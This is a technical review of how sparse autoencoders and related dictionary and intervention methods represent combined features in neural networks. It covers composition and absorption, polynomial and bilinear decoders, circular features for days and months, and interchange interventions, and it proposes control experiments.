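A researcher who probes OthelloGPT has to choose the labels, and "black or white" was a bad choice. An SAE needs no labels, but its training loss biases it toward codes with few active latents. One way to get such a code is to use a single latent for a common combination of features, so a "red triangle" latent can appear even when the network stores only "red" and "triangle".

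### Why one latent costs less than two

Take an activation that is the sum of two perpendicular feature directions of length one, h = v_red + v_triangle. An SAE whose decoder directions also have length one can reconstruct it in two ways:

- separate latents: h = 1 · v_red + 1 · v_triangle
- one combined latent: h = √2 · u, where u = (v_red + v_triangle)/√2

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' values, is 2 for the separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, for the combined one. The combined latent also halves the number of active latents. In top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents, training therefore also favors the combined latent, because the freed slot can be used for another feature.

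Giving each combination of features its own latent requires a larger dictionary. Five colours and three shapes need 8 latents if each feature has its own, or 15 if each pair does. Fifty of each need 100 or 2,500. An SAE with a limited number of latents should therefore combine mainly the frequent pairs. It will have no latent for a pair that never occurred in training, which may contribute to the failures on new combinations that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found.

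If the two features vary in strength, a combined latent alone can't reconstruct every activation, but it can still lower the L1 penalty. Let red have strength a and triangle a smaller strength b. A dictionary with all three latents can set the combined one to √2·b and "red" to a − b, which gives an L1 penalty of about a + 0.41b instead of a + b. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *C2R*, for both the L1 penalty and top-k. Their proof assumes that the combined and separate latents reconstruct the activations equally well. A single fully combined latent can do this only if the ratio of the features' strengths is fixed.

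### The toy experiment and its flaw

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn such combinations. Each input had one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained SAEs on the compressed activations.

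When colour and shape always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned combined directions, and only one of five learned any separate feature. When the strengths were independent, almost all of the SAEs learned the combinations, and more cleanly. An extra penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help.

Commenters objected that the first dataset had no separate features to find. If red and triangle always occur with equal strength, every activation lies on one of two diagonal lines, and the diagonals are the natural description of the data. Anders agreed. For the second dataset, one commenter argued that the diagonals are also the main directions of variation. But those activations fill a square evenly, and such a square has the same variance in every direction. The L1 penalty explains the result better. The table gives its average value for perfect reconstructions with four latents,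 when strengths are uniform between 0 and 1:

| Inputs | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% with only a colour or only a shape | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the second row, combined latents have only a 6% lower L1 penalty, yet the SAEs learned them almost every time. The data contain some evidence of the original features, because colour and shape are statistically independent and coordinates along the diagonals are not, but the L1 penalty doesn't reward independence.

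Anders and colleagues also trained SAEs on the third kind of data. More SAEs found the separate features, but not reliably, even though separate latents clearly give a lower training loss there. The failure must therefore come from the optimisation. With so few dimensions, SAEs may get stuck in worse solutions, so the experiment is better evidence that combined latents can arise than of how often they do in a large model.

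### Splitting, absorption and composition

Later work distinguishes three ways in which latents can fail to match features. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Splitting: the SAE has latents for commas and for question marks but none for punctuation in general.
- Absorption: a latent for female names stops responding to "Lily" because a more specific latent has taken over that name.
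- Composition: the SAE has a latent for "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

Absorption follows from the same arithmetic as composition. Suppose "Lily" always comes with "female name", so the activation for "Lily" is v_name + v_Lily. A latent that points along the sum can reconstruct it alone with a sparsity penalty of 1.41, while the general latent stays inactive. Here the lower penalty doesn't require a larger dictionary, since there are two latents either way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that an SAE fails to recover features that form such a hierarchy even if all of them are linear and rarely active.

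Researchers measure composition by checking how similar an SAE's decoder directions are to one another, or by training a second SAE on those directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced the second method, which they call a meta-SAE, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Their meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". This shows that a latent need not be a basic unit. The parts may not be basic units either, because they are latents of another SAE, whose sparsity penalty can also produce combinations.

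Changing the training can reduce these problems. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. The smallest has too few latents to give each combination its own, so its latents have to be more general. On GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found much less composition in Matryoshka SAEs, and in their own tree-shaped design, than in an ordinary top-k SAE. A fourth design, based on matching pursuit, gave the best reconstructions but did worse than the top-k SAE on splitting and absorption, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents are separate features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that latents in Matryoshka SAEs can still be redundant or composed.

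Researchers can also easily infer false relations between latents. In a common method, one latent counts as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. Cao and colleagues found that a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those words. Another latent, active on 20% of all tokens with no clear meaning, counted as the parent of most latents that they could interpret.

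### What a "red triangle" latent is evidence of

A latent that responds only to pictures with a red triangle is compatible with at least three codes. The activation may be just the sum of the "red" and "triangle" features. In that case, the latent's score is 1.41 when both features are present and 0.71 when only one is, so a threshold between these values makes it respond only to the pair. The network may instead have a separate direction for the conjunction "red and triangle", or it may bind the colour to the shape.

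The latent's direction can help separate the first two. If the sparsity penalty alone produced the latent, its direction should lie in the plane of v_red and v_triangle. If the network adds a unit-length conjunction direction t, perpendicular to both, the latent should point along v_red + v_triangle + t, and its component outside that plane should be 58% of its length. A measure of composition based on similar directions would flag both latents, since both are similar to v_red. A component outside the plane also has other explanations. For example, many red triangles in photographs are warning signs, and "warning sign" may be its own feature.

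With either result, a "red triangle" latent would not by itself be evidence that the model binds red to triangle. As with a probe, showing binding requires the latent to respond differently to the two pictures in a swapped pair.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

If activations are sums of features and latents match those features, then the latents active for a combination should be the union of those active for its parts. For example, the latents active for a shovel should stay active for a yellow shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) call this property union consistency in *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

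They first tested it on artificial activations made by adding known, nearly perpendicular directions. In 50 dimensions with up to 100 features, they compared the latents for each pair of features with the union of the latents for each of the two features alone. The overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same held in 1,000 dimensions once the SAE was wide enough.

This baseline is weaker than it seems, because an SAE with the same latents active on every input would get a perfect score without distinguishing any features. Bolik and colleagues warn of a similar problem with very narrow SAEs. The artificial features were also independent of one another, so there was little training pressure for the SAE to learn combinations.

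To test real models, they wrote 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, placed each phrase in a sentence of the form "This is a …", and recorded the latents active on the noun. They measured what share of the bare noun's latents were no longer active. This share was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective it rose to around 50% in the deeper layers, and with five it grew by roughly another 20 percentage points. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

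Bolik and colleagues point out that a top-k SAE cannot pass this test. If exactly 32 latents are active on a one-token noun and adding an adjective activates 8 new ones, then 8 of the original latents must turn off, a loss of 25% whatever the model does. They used top-k SAEs for GPT-2 Small, so losses in that model are weak evidence. The Gemma SAEs use a learned threshold for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary.

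### Did the model change, or only the latents?

The encoder is a fixed function of the activation h, so a latent can switch off only if h changes. If the adjective adds a vector Δ to h, the score of latent i changes by eᵢ·Δ, where eᵢ is the latent's row of the encoder. If this change is negative enough, the latent switches off, even if everything that was in h is still there.

The combined latents in the toy experiment show how large this effect can be. Red alone activates both "red triangle" and "red circle", but red and triangle together, at equal strength, activate only "red triangle". Half of red's latents disappear even though the activation is just the sum of the two features. High losses are therefore evidence against treating the list of active latents as a list of features, but they aren't evidence that the model's features combine in some way other than addition.

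Bolik and colleagues tested several possible reasons why latents were lost. In one test, they applied each layer's SAE to the activations of earlier layers to see whether the lost latents had been active there. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, and the share was lower for those lost in early and late layers. Most of these previously active latents had been active on the noun itself. The model may have used the feature and then stopped representing it, though an SAE trained on one layer can be inaccurate on another.

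They also found that in the same Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents, which had been active in earlier layers, had a score near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Most had therefore lost the input that activated them and were not strongly suppressed. In Mistral-7B, almost all such scores were clearly negative. In the Gemma SAEs, "near zero" includes values just under the threshold, so a latent that was barely active before counts as fully lost after a small drop. Weighting each latent by its activation strength would show how much this matters.

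Two known problems with SAEs could explain part of the loss:

- Interference. Adding random combinations of latent directions to the activation switched off a similar share of latents in some layers, but in the Gemma models mostly in early and middle ones, whereas real losses grew with depth. These additions were as long as the activation itself and used up to 2,000 latents, so they are a poor imitation of one adjective.
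- Absorption. Bolik and colleagues think it can't be the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs, which use Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, lost about as many latents as the others. But the other SAEs were trained on other models, so this comparison mixes two differences.

Some latents probably should switch off when an adjective is added. Changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" separates the noun from the article, so a latent for "noun directly after an article" should no longer be active. This would fit the finding that the first adjective caused the largest loss of latents and later ones usually caused less. A fairer baseline would start from phrases that already have an adjective. The latents that "yellow shovel" shares with "green shovel" should stay active in "old shovel".

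A linear probe could distinguish between the two explanations more directly. One would train it to tell "shovel" from other nouns in bare phrases, then test it on phrases with adjectives. If the probe still works when the latents disappear, the activation contains the information in the same linear form, and the SAE loses it.

### Whether the effects of latents add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked whether the combined effect of several latents on the model's output is the sum of their separate effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed some of them by subtracting each one's value times its decoder direction. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded one number, such as the difference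 between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms.

With two latents, the departure from a sum is

g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

where g is the recorded number. With 16 latents there are 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted a sum of separate effects to 256 of them, and measured its error on the rest as a share of the variance. For comparison, if the output were the AND of two latents, a sum would leave one third of the variance unexplained. For XOR it would leave all of it.

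The median share was between 1.5% and 8.2% in the main comparison of three models on six tasks. The effects of the latents already present in an activation are therefore nearly additive. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved the predictions in all 18 cases and raised the average correlation between predicted and actual subset rankings from 0.978 to 0.996.

This is stronger evidence about the later layers than about the code. Removing latents changes the activation by a sum of vectors, whatever those vectors mean. If the later layers responded linearly to these changes, the effects would add up exactly for any set of directions, even random ones. The effects could add up almost exactly in a network that has conjunction directions, because a "red triangle" latent counts as a single latent here, and they could fail to add up in a network that stores "red" and "triangle" separately and combines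 them later.

The results across layers support this interpretation. The unexplained share fell from an early layer to a late one in eight of nine comparisons. When Mistral-7B copied a name, for example, it fell from 17.7% to 2.0%. The share also fell in eight of nine comparisons when random rotations of the same directions replaced the latents. At least part of the drop must therefore occur because fewer layers remain to combine the directions.

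The rotations also served as a baseline for the SAE, because they kept the total contribution of the 16 latents and the space it lies in but divided it among other directions. The SAE's own directions left less variance unexplained than the rotated ones in all 18 cases. The figures were 2.2% and 12.0% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, but they were nearly equal in one other case. Ma and colleagues conclude that the SAE's directions give a simpler description of the behaviour. The difference could also arise because a few latents are much larger than the rest. If one latent causes nearly all of the effect, the effects add up automatically, because any function of a single on/off switch is a constant plus one term. A rotation spreads that latent over many directions and so creates interactions. A baseline that also kept the sizes of the contributions would show which explanation is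 right.

Summing separate effects works much less well for predicting the combined effect of steering, where one adds directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. The directions act in different layers, so an early one changes the activations to which a later one is added.

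### SAEs on codes with a known answer

Small trained networks offer a cleaner test than language models when researchers have worked out how they encode information. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes a transformer that records the order of two items in the relative sizes of their features, with no separate feature for order. In the simplest version of this encoding, "A, B" becomes 2v_A + v_B, and "B, A" becomes v_A + 2v_B. Both contain the same two features, so the list of active latents can be the same for both orders.

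*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) trained SAEs on this network. In one SAE, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.81 with how much more the model attends to the first item than to the second. For 98% of latents, the correlation was below 0.004. Scaling this latent swapped the order in 50% of all outputs, and in 78% of those where the latent was active. The SAE captured the relation in the latent's value, so a test that only checks which latents are on, like the one with adjectives, could miss it.

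*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) studies binding in a two-layer transformer that answers questions about facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". The first layer writes an address for each fact and stores the answer separately. The address is roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, and the second layer finds the answer by matching addresses. Every address contains one entity and one relation, as every input in the toy experiment contained one colour and one shape. With 20 entities and 5 relations, the network would need only 25 directions for its addresses, but the sparsity penalty would favour up to 100 latents, one per pair, such as "Alice's home". An analyst who found these latents might wrongly conclude that the network stores each pair separately, when it adds two reusable vectors.

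An SAE's performance can't show whether separate latents or shared fillers and roles are the right description of the activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fitted tensor products to the activations and built SAEs directly from the fitted products. These SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained in the usual way, so the same activations support both descriptions.

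### SAEs on random networks

An interpretable latent need not reflect anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can also find interpretable latents in transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that text is already sparse. Each token is one of many possible words, and even a random network preserves some information about which words occurred. Attention with random weights mixes neighbouring tokens, so the activation at "triangle" will contain some information about "red" whenever the text says "red triangle". If the phrase is common, the sparsity penalty alone can lead the SAE to represent both words with one latent. Random layers can also compute ANDs of their inputs, which would give such a latent a conjunction direction that did not come from training.

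A study that reports latents for combinations should therefore train a second SAE, with the same size and sparsity, on a copy of the model that has random weights and reads the same text. If the second SAE has as many "red triangle" latents as the first, those latents are not evidence that training taught the model to combine the two features. If it has fewer, the study still needs the swapped pictures to show whether the extra latents in the first SAE record binding.

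## Dictionary methods that allow interactions and multi-dimensional features

An ordinary SAE's decoder can only add up latent directions. If a network adds an extra component to its activations whenever two features occur together, the SAE has to either dedicate a latent to the pair or leave that component in its reconstruction error. Some newer dictionary methods can represent such components using products of latents or of the activation's coordinates. Others still add up features but let a single feature span several dimensions.

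### PolySAE: products of latents

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the problem with "Starbucks", whose meaning is more than "star" plus "coffee". PolySAE keeps the usual SAE encoder, but its decoder is a polynomial in the latents z:

ĥ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

- Az is the ordinary sum of latent directions.
- B(z ⊗ z) adds a direction for each pair of latents, multiplied by zᵢzⱼ.
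- Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z) does the same for triples.
- λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 16,384 latents, B alone would have about 206 billion entries. PolySAE therefore compresses the latents to 64 weighted sums, squares each sum, and maps the 64 results back to 768 dimensions. Squaring creates the products, because (u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² contains 2u₁u₂z₁z₂. PolySAE handles triples the same way, using cubes instead of squares. This adds only about 3% more parameters, but the directions for all pairs have to be combinations of the same 64 vectors.

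Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three rules for choosing the active latents. The PolySAEs had higher reconstruction error in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower error in three and the same error in two. A PolySAE can copy any ordinary SAE by setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero, so the higher errors must come from training. The reconstruction results therefore give no evidence of interactions that a linear decoder misses.

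The probing results are better. Each probe used either one or five latents to classify texts, for example by topic or language. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The five-latent scores are the one-latent scores plus the published gains.

| Model | SAE, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | SAE, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
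| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

PolySAE leads by an average of 8.3 points with one latent and 5.5 with five. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that a difference in one-latent accuracy between single runs has to be about 3.5 points to be reliable, and this threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs. PolySAE led in all twelve one-latent comparisons, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

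However, the probes take only the latents as input, not the products, so PolySAE's lead shows that training with its decoder produced latents that match the labels better. The products may have absorbed variation due to context, as Koromilas and colleagues suggest. But PolySAE's linear term also differs, because it is built from a matrix with perpendicular columns, and their main ablation compares only decoders that include products. Training the same decoder with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero would show how much the products contribute.

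### What the learned interactions show

Some of the strongest interactions are easy to interpret:

- "coffee" and "star" in a text about Starbucks
- "genetic" and "mod" in "genetically modified"
- "secret" and "WikiLeaks" in the title "WikiSecrets"
- "-ing", "stock market" and "invest" in "Investing.com"

Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate how well 70,000 pairs of latents with non-negligible interactions matched a compound concept, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Rating randomly paired latents the same way would show how many of these matches are coincidences.

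They also argue that the interactions capture more than co-occurrence. The strength of the interaction between two latents had a correlation of 0.06 with how often they were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. This comparison is uneven, because covariance is computed from joint activity and interaction strength from the decoder's weights. Interaction strengths computed from random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

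The steering experiment doesn't test the interactions either, because the vector added for each pair of PolySAE latents was the sum of their directions from Az, without the pair's direction from B. Koromilas and colleagues added these vectors to GPT-2's activations for 27 compound concepts and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's directions beat the ordinary SAE's for 21 concepts. With "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL".

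PolySAE also can't bind features by multiplying them, because the product of "red" and "square" is present in both pictures of a swapped pair, whichever shape is red. PolySAE can represent a conjunction direction without a separate latent for the pair, but binding would still require latents that record which features belong together.

### Bilinear autoencoders: products of coordinates

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the multiplication in the encoder. Each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the activation's coordinates:

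f = (l·h)(r·h)

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hhᵀ, the matrix of all pairwise products of the coordinates of the activation vector h, instead of h itself. For the 1,024-dimensional activations of Qwen3-0.6B, this matrix has about a million entries, but the loss can be computed without constructing it.

PolySAE multiplies latents that can each be interpreted by themselves, and a product is nonzero only if both of its latents are active. In a bilinear autoencoder, the latent is itself a product, and its two factors need not correspond to any feature. If an activation stores two bits a and b separately, and both factors equal a − b, then the latent is (a − b)², which equals a XOR b. As with a quadratic probe, finding such a latent is not evidence that the network computed the XOR.

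*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the bilinear autoencoder on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Each latent is the square of one weighted sum in the first version, a combination of a few such squares in the second, and any combination of them in the third. Reconstruction error fell from the first version to the third in every layer tested. Almost any data would give this order, because each version can express everything the previous one can.

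The shape of the latents is more informative. Five dimensions captured most of the typical latent in the second version, and some of these latents responded to recognisable groups, such as years or references to the United States. But when two autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, their individual latents agreed by just 15–50%, although the spaces they covered agreed by over 90% at similar sparsity. A single bilinear latent is therefore weak evidence of a unit in the model. Neither paper tests whether the model uses these structures, and both leave this to future work.

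### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, look for features that need more than one dimension but still add up like ordinary ones. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are either

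- statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or
- never active at the same time, as with separate directions for different dog breeds.

Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Points spread around a circle are irreducible because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are nonzero almost everywhere. Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely each candidate feature fits them.

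An ordinary SAE tends to break up a circle. Two latents could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a short arc. To find such groups, Engels and colleagues:

1. clustered latents with similar decoder directions
2. reconstructed the activations using one cluster at a time
3. looked for irreducible shapes in the result

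GPT-2 Small had circular representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 clusters ordered by irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circular representations of days and months.

The clustering step may miss other cases. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined three latents each for days, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1 8B. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate the three groups, but patterns of joint activity did.

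To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. They then edited the activation on the token for the starting day. They changed its position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other information about the day in that activation could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8, the circle found through SAE clusters worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels.

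Moving the activation to other points in the plane showed that the answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

A circular feature, such as the days of the week, has two coordinates, each with its own direction in the activation. Linear probes can read both coordinates, and a flat boundary can separate any one day from the other six. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in this sense. But the features don't capture binding, because the sum of the points for Monday and Friday doesn't record which day goes with which event.

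The calculation with days, unlike their storage, does involve an interaction. If α is the angle for the starting day and β the angle for the number of days to add, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The model can store both angles linearly and still have to combine them non-linearly to find the answer.

### Why a better fit can be misleading

An interaction term can improve reconstruction even if the network only adds features. Suppose the activation is x₁v₁ + x₂v₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors, and v₁·v₂ = 0.2. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each vector and subtracts 0.2, so that neither latent activates when only the other feature is present.

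| Features present | z₁ | z₂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.8 | 0 | v₁ |
| second | 0 | 0.8 | v₂ |
| both | 1 | 1 | v₁ + v₂ |

A linear decoder needs the directions 1.25v₁ and 1.25v₂ to reconstruct the first two rows exactly. It then reconstructs the third row as 1.25(v₁ + v₂) instead of v₁ + v₂. Adding −0.25(v₁ + v₂)z₁z₂ makes all three rows exact. The interaction term corrects an error in the encoder and is not evidence of how the network combines features.

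With two features, a better encoder would avoid this error. However, O'Neill and colleagues proved that the standard encoder cannot recover every combination when many features are in superposition. The direction of the interaction also doesn't reliably show whether it represents a conjunction or corrects an encoder error. In this example, it lies in the plane of v₁ and v₂, while a conjunction direction would point out of that plane. But if the pair also activates a third latent by mistake, a product that cancels this error will point out of the plane too.

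The same problem affects attempts to measure what SAEs miss. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split an SAE's error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder, the "nonlinear error". In middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the SAEs grew larger at fixed sparsity. They suggest that it may contain nonlinear transformations of features, which larger SAEs might never learn.

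The SAE's total error is h − ĥ, where h is the original activation and ĥ is the SAE's output. Since h is a linear function of itself, the nonlinear error is the difference between ĥ and the best approximation of ĥ that is linear in h. An imperfect SAE can produce this nonlinear error even on purely additive data.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on sums of random directions, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three of the four explained only 67–73% of the variance and recovered almost none of the true features. A more flexible decoder might explain some of the remaining variance even though the data contain no interactions.

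### The missing control

The way to check for this is to train both decoders on data with and without interactions:

1. Generate additive activations Σ xᵢvᵢ from known features.
2. Generate bound activations from the same features, active equally often and in the same combinations, but add a direction tᵢⱼ whenever features i and j belong to the same object. Rescale them to the same total variance.
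3. Train a linear and a polynomial decoder on each dataset, with the same number of latents, the same sparsity and several random seeds.
4. Subtract the polynomial decoder's error from the linear decoder's error on each dataset.

The polynomial decoder's improvement over the linear decoder on additive data measures the benefit of flexibility alone. Only a larger improvement on bound data is evidence that the method detects interactions. The linear decoder should also get extra latents, about 450 for GPT-2 Small, to match the polynomial decoder's parameter count.

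The bound data need more possible pairs than the SAE has latents. Otherwise, a linear decoder could give each pair its own latent and would need no products. For example, one experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses sequences with 20 possible numbers in six positions, which makes only 120 number–position pairs. The test set should also include swapped pairs of objects.

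It would help to run the comparison again with the true feature strengths in place of learned latents. On additive data, products should then not improve the results, so any improvement in the first run must come from errors in the latents. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a similar design for other machine-learning models. It tests methods for explaining interactions on the true function and on models fitted to noisy samples, because fitting can create interactions that the true function lacks.

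No one appears to have published this control for PolySAE or bilinear autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides some of the material for it, namely synthetic activations with known feature directions. Chanin used a version with 16,384 additive features to test ordinary SAEs, and built probing tasks for single features and for combinations such as ANDs. Running PolySAE on the same tasks would show whether its probing lead depends on interactions. If it led by eight points there too, its lead on language models would not be evidence that the models' features interact.

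## Intervention tests, and how a flexible mapping can produce a false positive

Probes and dictionaries can't show that a network uses what they find. An interchange intervention tests this by changing the activation so that one variable of a hypothesised algorithm takes the value it has on a different input. It then checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give with that value. This requires a map that identifies which part of the activation represents the variable. If the map is flexible enough, a network can pass the test without using the variable.

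### How a swap works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that computes p AND q for two bits. It has two hidden neurons,

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. To test this, she takes a base input with p = 0 and q = 1, and a source input with p = 1 and q = 1. If h₁ stores p, copying h₁ from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "true". But the copied h₁ is 0.60 and the base h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

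The guess was nearly right, because the network stores both bits in a rotated form. Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees gives

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

Copying y₁ and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", so the first failure was an artefact of the basis.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it:

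1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task, and choose one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, which give the activations h_b and h_s. Replace h_b with h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b), where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one.
4. Run the rest of the network, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
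5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the two outputs agree as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Test R on new pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means that every intervention has the same effect in both. But several algorithms can get a perfect score on the same network.

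### What a swap adds to a probe

A probe can read an XOR that no later layer uses, as may have happened in LLaMA-2-13B. Swapping in a different value for an unused XOR would leave the output unchanged. The swap also tests the rest of the algorithm, because it succeeds only if the output reflects the new value of the swapped variable and the old values of all the others.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a task about relations. Given four objects w, x, y and z, the network has to determine whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. They found directions for both equalities, with 100% accuracy.

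They also reached 100% on a language task in which the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But there the subspace split into two parts, one for each word, so the swap had replaced both words and the network could have worked out the entailment afterwards. In the equality task no such split was possible, so the network had computed the relation itself. A successful swap of a relation therefore needs a second check, for whether the subspace splits in this way. Without it, the result is as ambiguous as a successful quadratic probe, since the network may represent only the inputs to the relation.

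### Sequences stored by magnitude

Distributed alignment search can find a variable only if some set of directions holds that variable and nothing else that matters. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that don't meet this condition. They trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. After reading, a network must reproduce the whole sequence from a single activation.

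They tested three hypotheses about that activation by changing tokens in it and checking the repeated sequence. In the first, each position has its own subspace. In the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. In the third, all positions share the same directions but use different magnitudes. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
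|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they must store the tokens somehow. Their gates, which control how much of each new token enters the activation, close gradually as the sequence goes on, so later tokens enter at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call the result an "onion", since one has to peel off the larger layers to see the smaller ones.

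A simplified case shows why linear methods fail here. Take sequences of three tokens, each A or B, stored along perpendicular directions v_A and v_B with magnitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The sequence B, A, A gives 0.75v_A + v_B. Now ask whether the second token is A:

- yes, if the strength along v_A is 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 or 1.75
- no, if it is 0, 0.25, 1 or 1.25

No threshold separates these two lists, and the strength along v_B doesn't help because it is always 1.75 minus the strength along v_A. A linear swap also fails, because all eight activations lie on one line, and copying an activation's location on that line copies the whole sequence. Yet adding 0.5(v_A − v_B) changes the second token from B to A. The activation is still a weighted sum of token directions, but a linear readout can't recover the token at every position.

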